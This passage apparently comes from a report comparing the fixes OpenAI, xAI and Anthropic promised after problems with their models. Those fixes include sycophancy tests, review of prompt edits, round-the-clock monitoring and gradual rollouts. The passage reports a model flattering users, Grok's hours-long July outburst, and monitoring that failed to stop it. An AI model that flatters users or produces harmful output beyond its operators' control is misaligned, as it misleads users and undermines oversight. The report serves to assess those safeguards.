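|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even on testers' judgement alone; add sycophancy tests; offer some updates first to volunteers | Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations |
| xAI, May 2025 | Prevent employees from changing the prompt without review | Publish prompts; monitor Grok's answers around the clock |
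| Anthropic, April 2026 | Test every Claude Code prompt change on each model; study the effect of individual lines; use waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Have more staff use the public version; explain product decisions in more depth |

OpenAI had let good ratings outweigh its testers' doubts, and its promises address that failure most directly. A volunteer trial would add less, because people who sign up to try new versions are probably not typical of the people flattery harms. There is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5 three months later, and it says it has used the replay method when deciding on releases.

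There is less evidence about whether testers can now stop a launch. When staff noticed GPT-5.5's goblin habit in testing, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. That was sensible for a harmless habit, but it does not show what would happen if testers objected to something serious that users liked. The best evidence would be a record of updates that OpenAI delayed or abandoned because testers objected, but OpenAI did not promise to publish one.

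xAI had already had a warning in the unapproved prompt edit of February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users spotted that edit in the prompt, which was open to them. The monitoring team that xAI promised in May was meant to respond faster when automated systems missed a problem, according to the statement reproduced by VentureBeat.

xAI did publish the prompts, but neither the published file nor a review of prompt edits would necessarily have revealed the old instructions behind the July failure. Reviewers would have needed to see the complete text that the software sent to the model. The July outburst also continued for hours after xAI had noticed it. If the monitoring team was in place by then, it lacked either the means to detect the problem quickly or the authority to switch Grok off.

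Anthropic's promises are the most specific, and several match the faults it had found. Testing individual lines of a prompt on more evaluations would probably have caught the length limit that made Claude Code worse. Having more staff use the public version would have helped less with the caching bug, since staff using that version had missed it.

Anthropic's commitment to gradual rollouts covers changes that "could trade off against intelligence", so someone has to recognise the risk beforehand. The lower effort setting clearly qualifies. The caching change might not have, since it was meant to save time and money without affecting the quality of Claude's work, and the load-balancing change that made the 2025 misrouting much worse was routine. A rule for every change, with a shorter trial for those that seemed safe, would have covered all three. Anthropic also promised more explanation,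 but two months later it released Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that could alter some answers.
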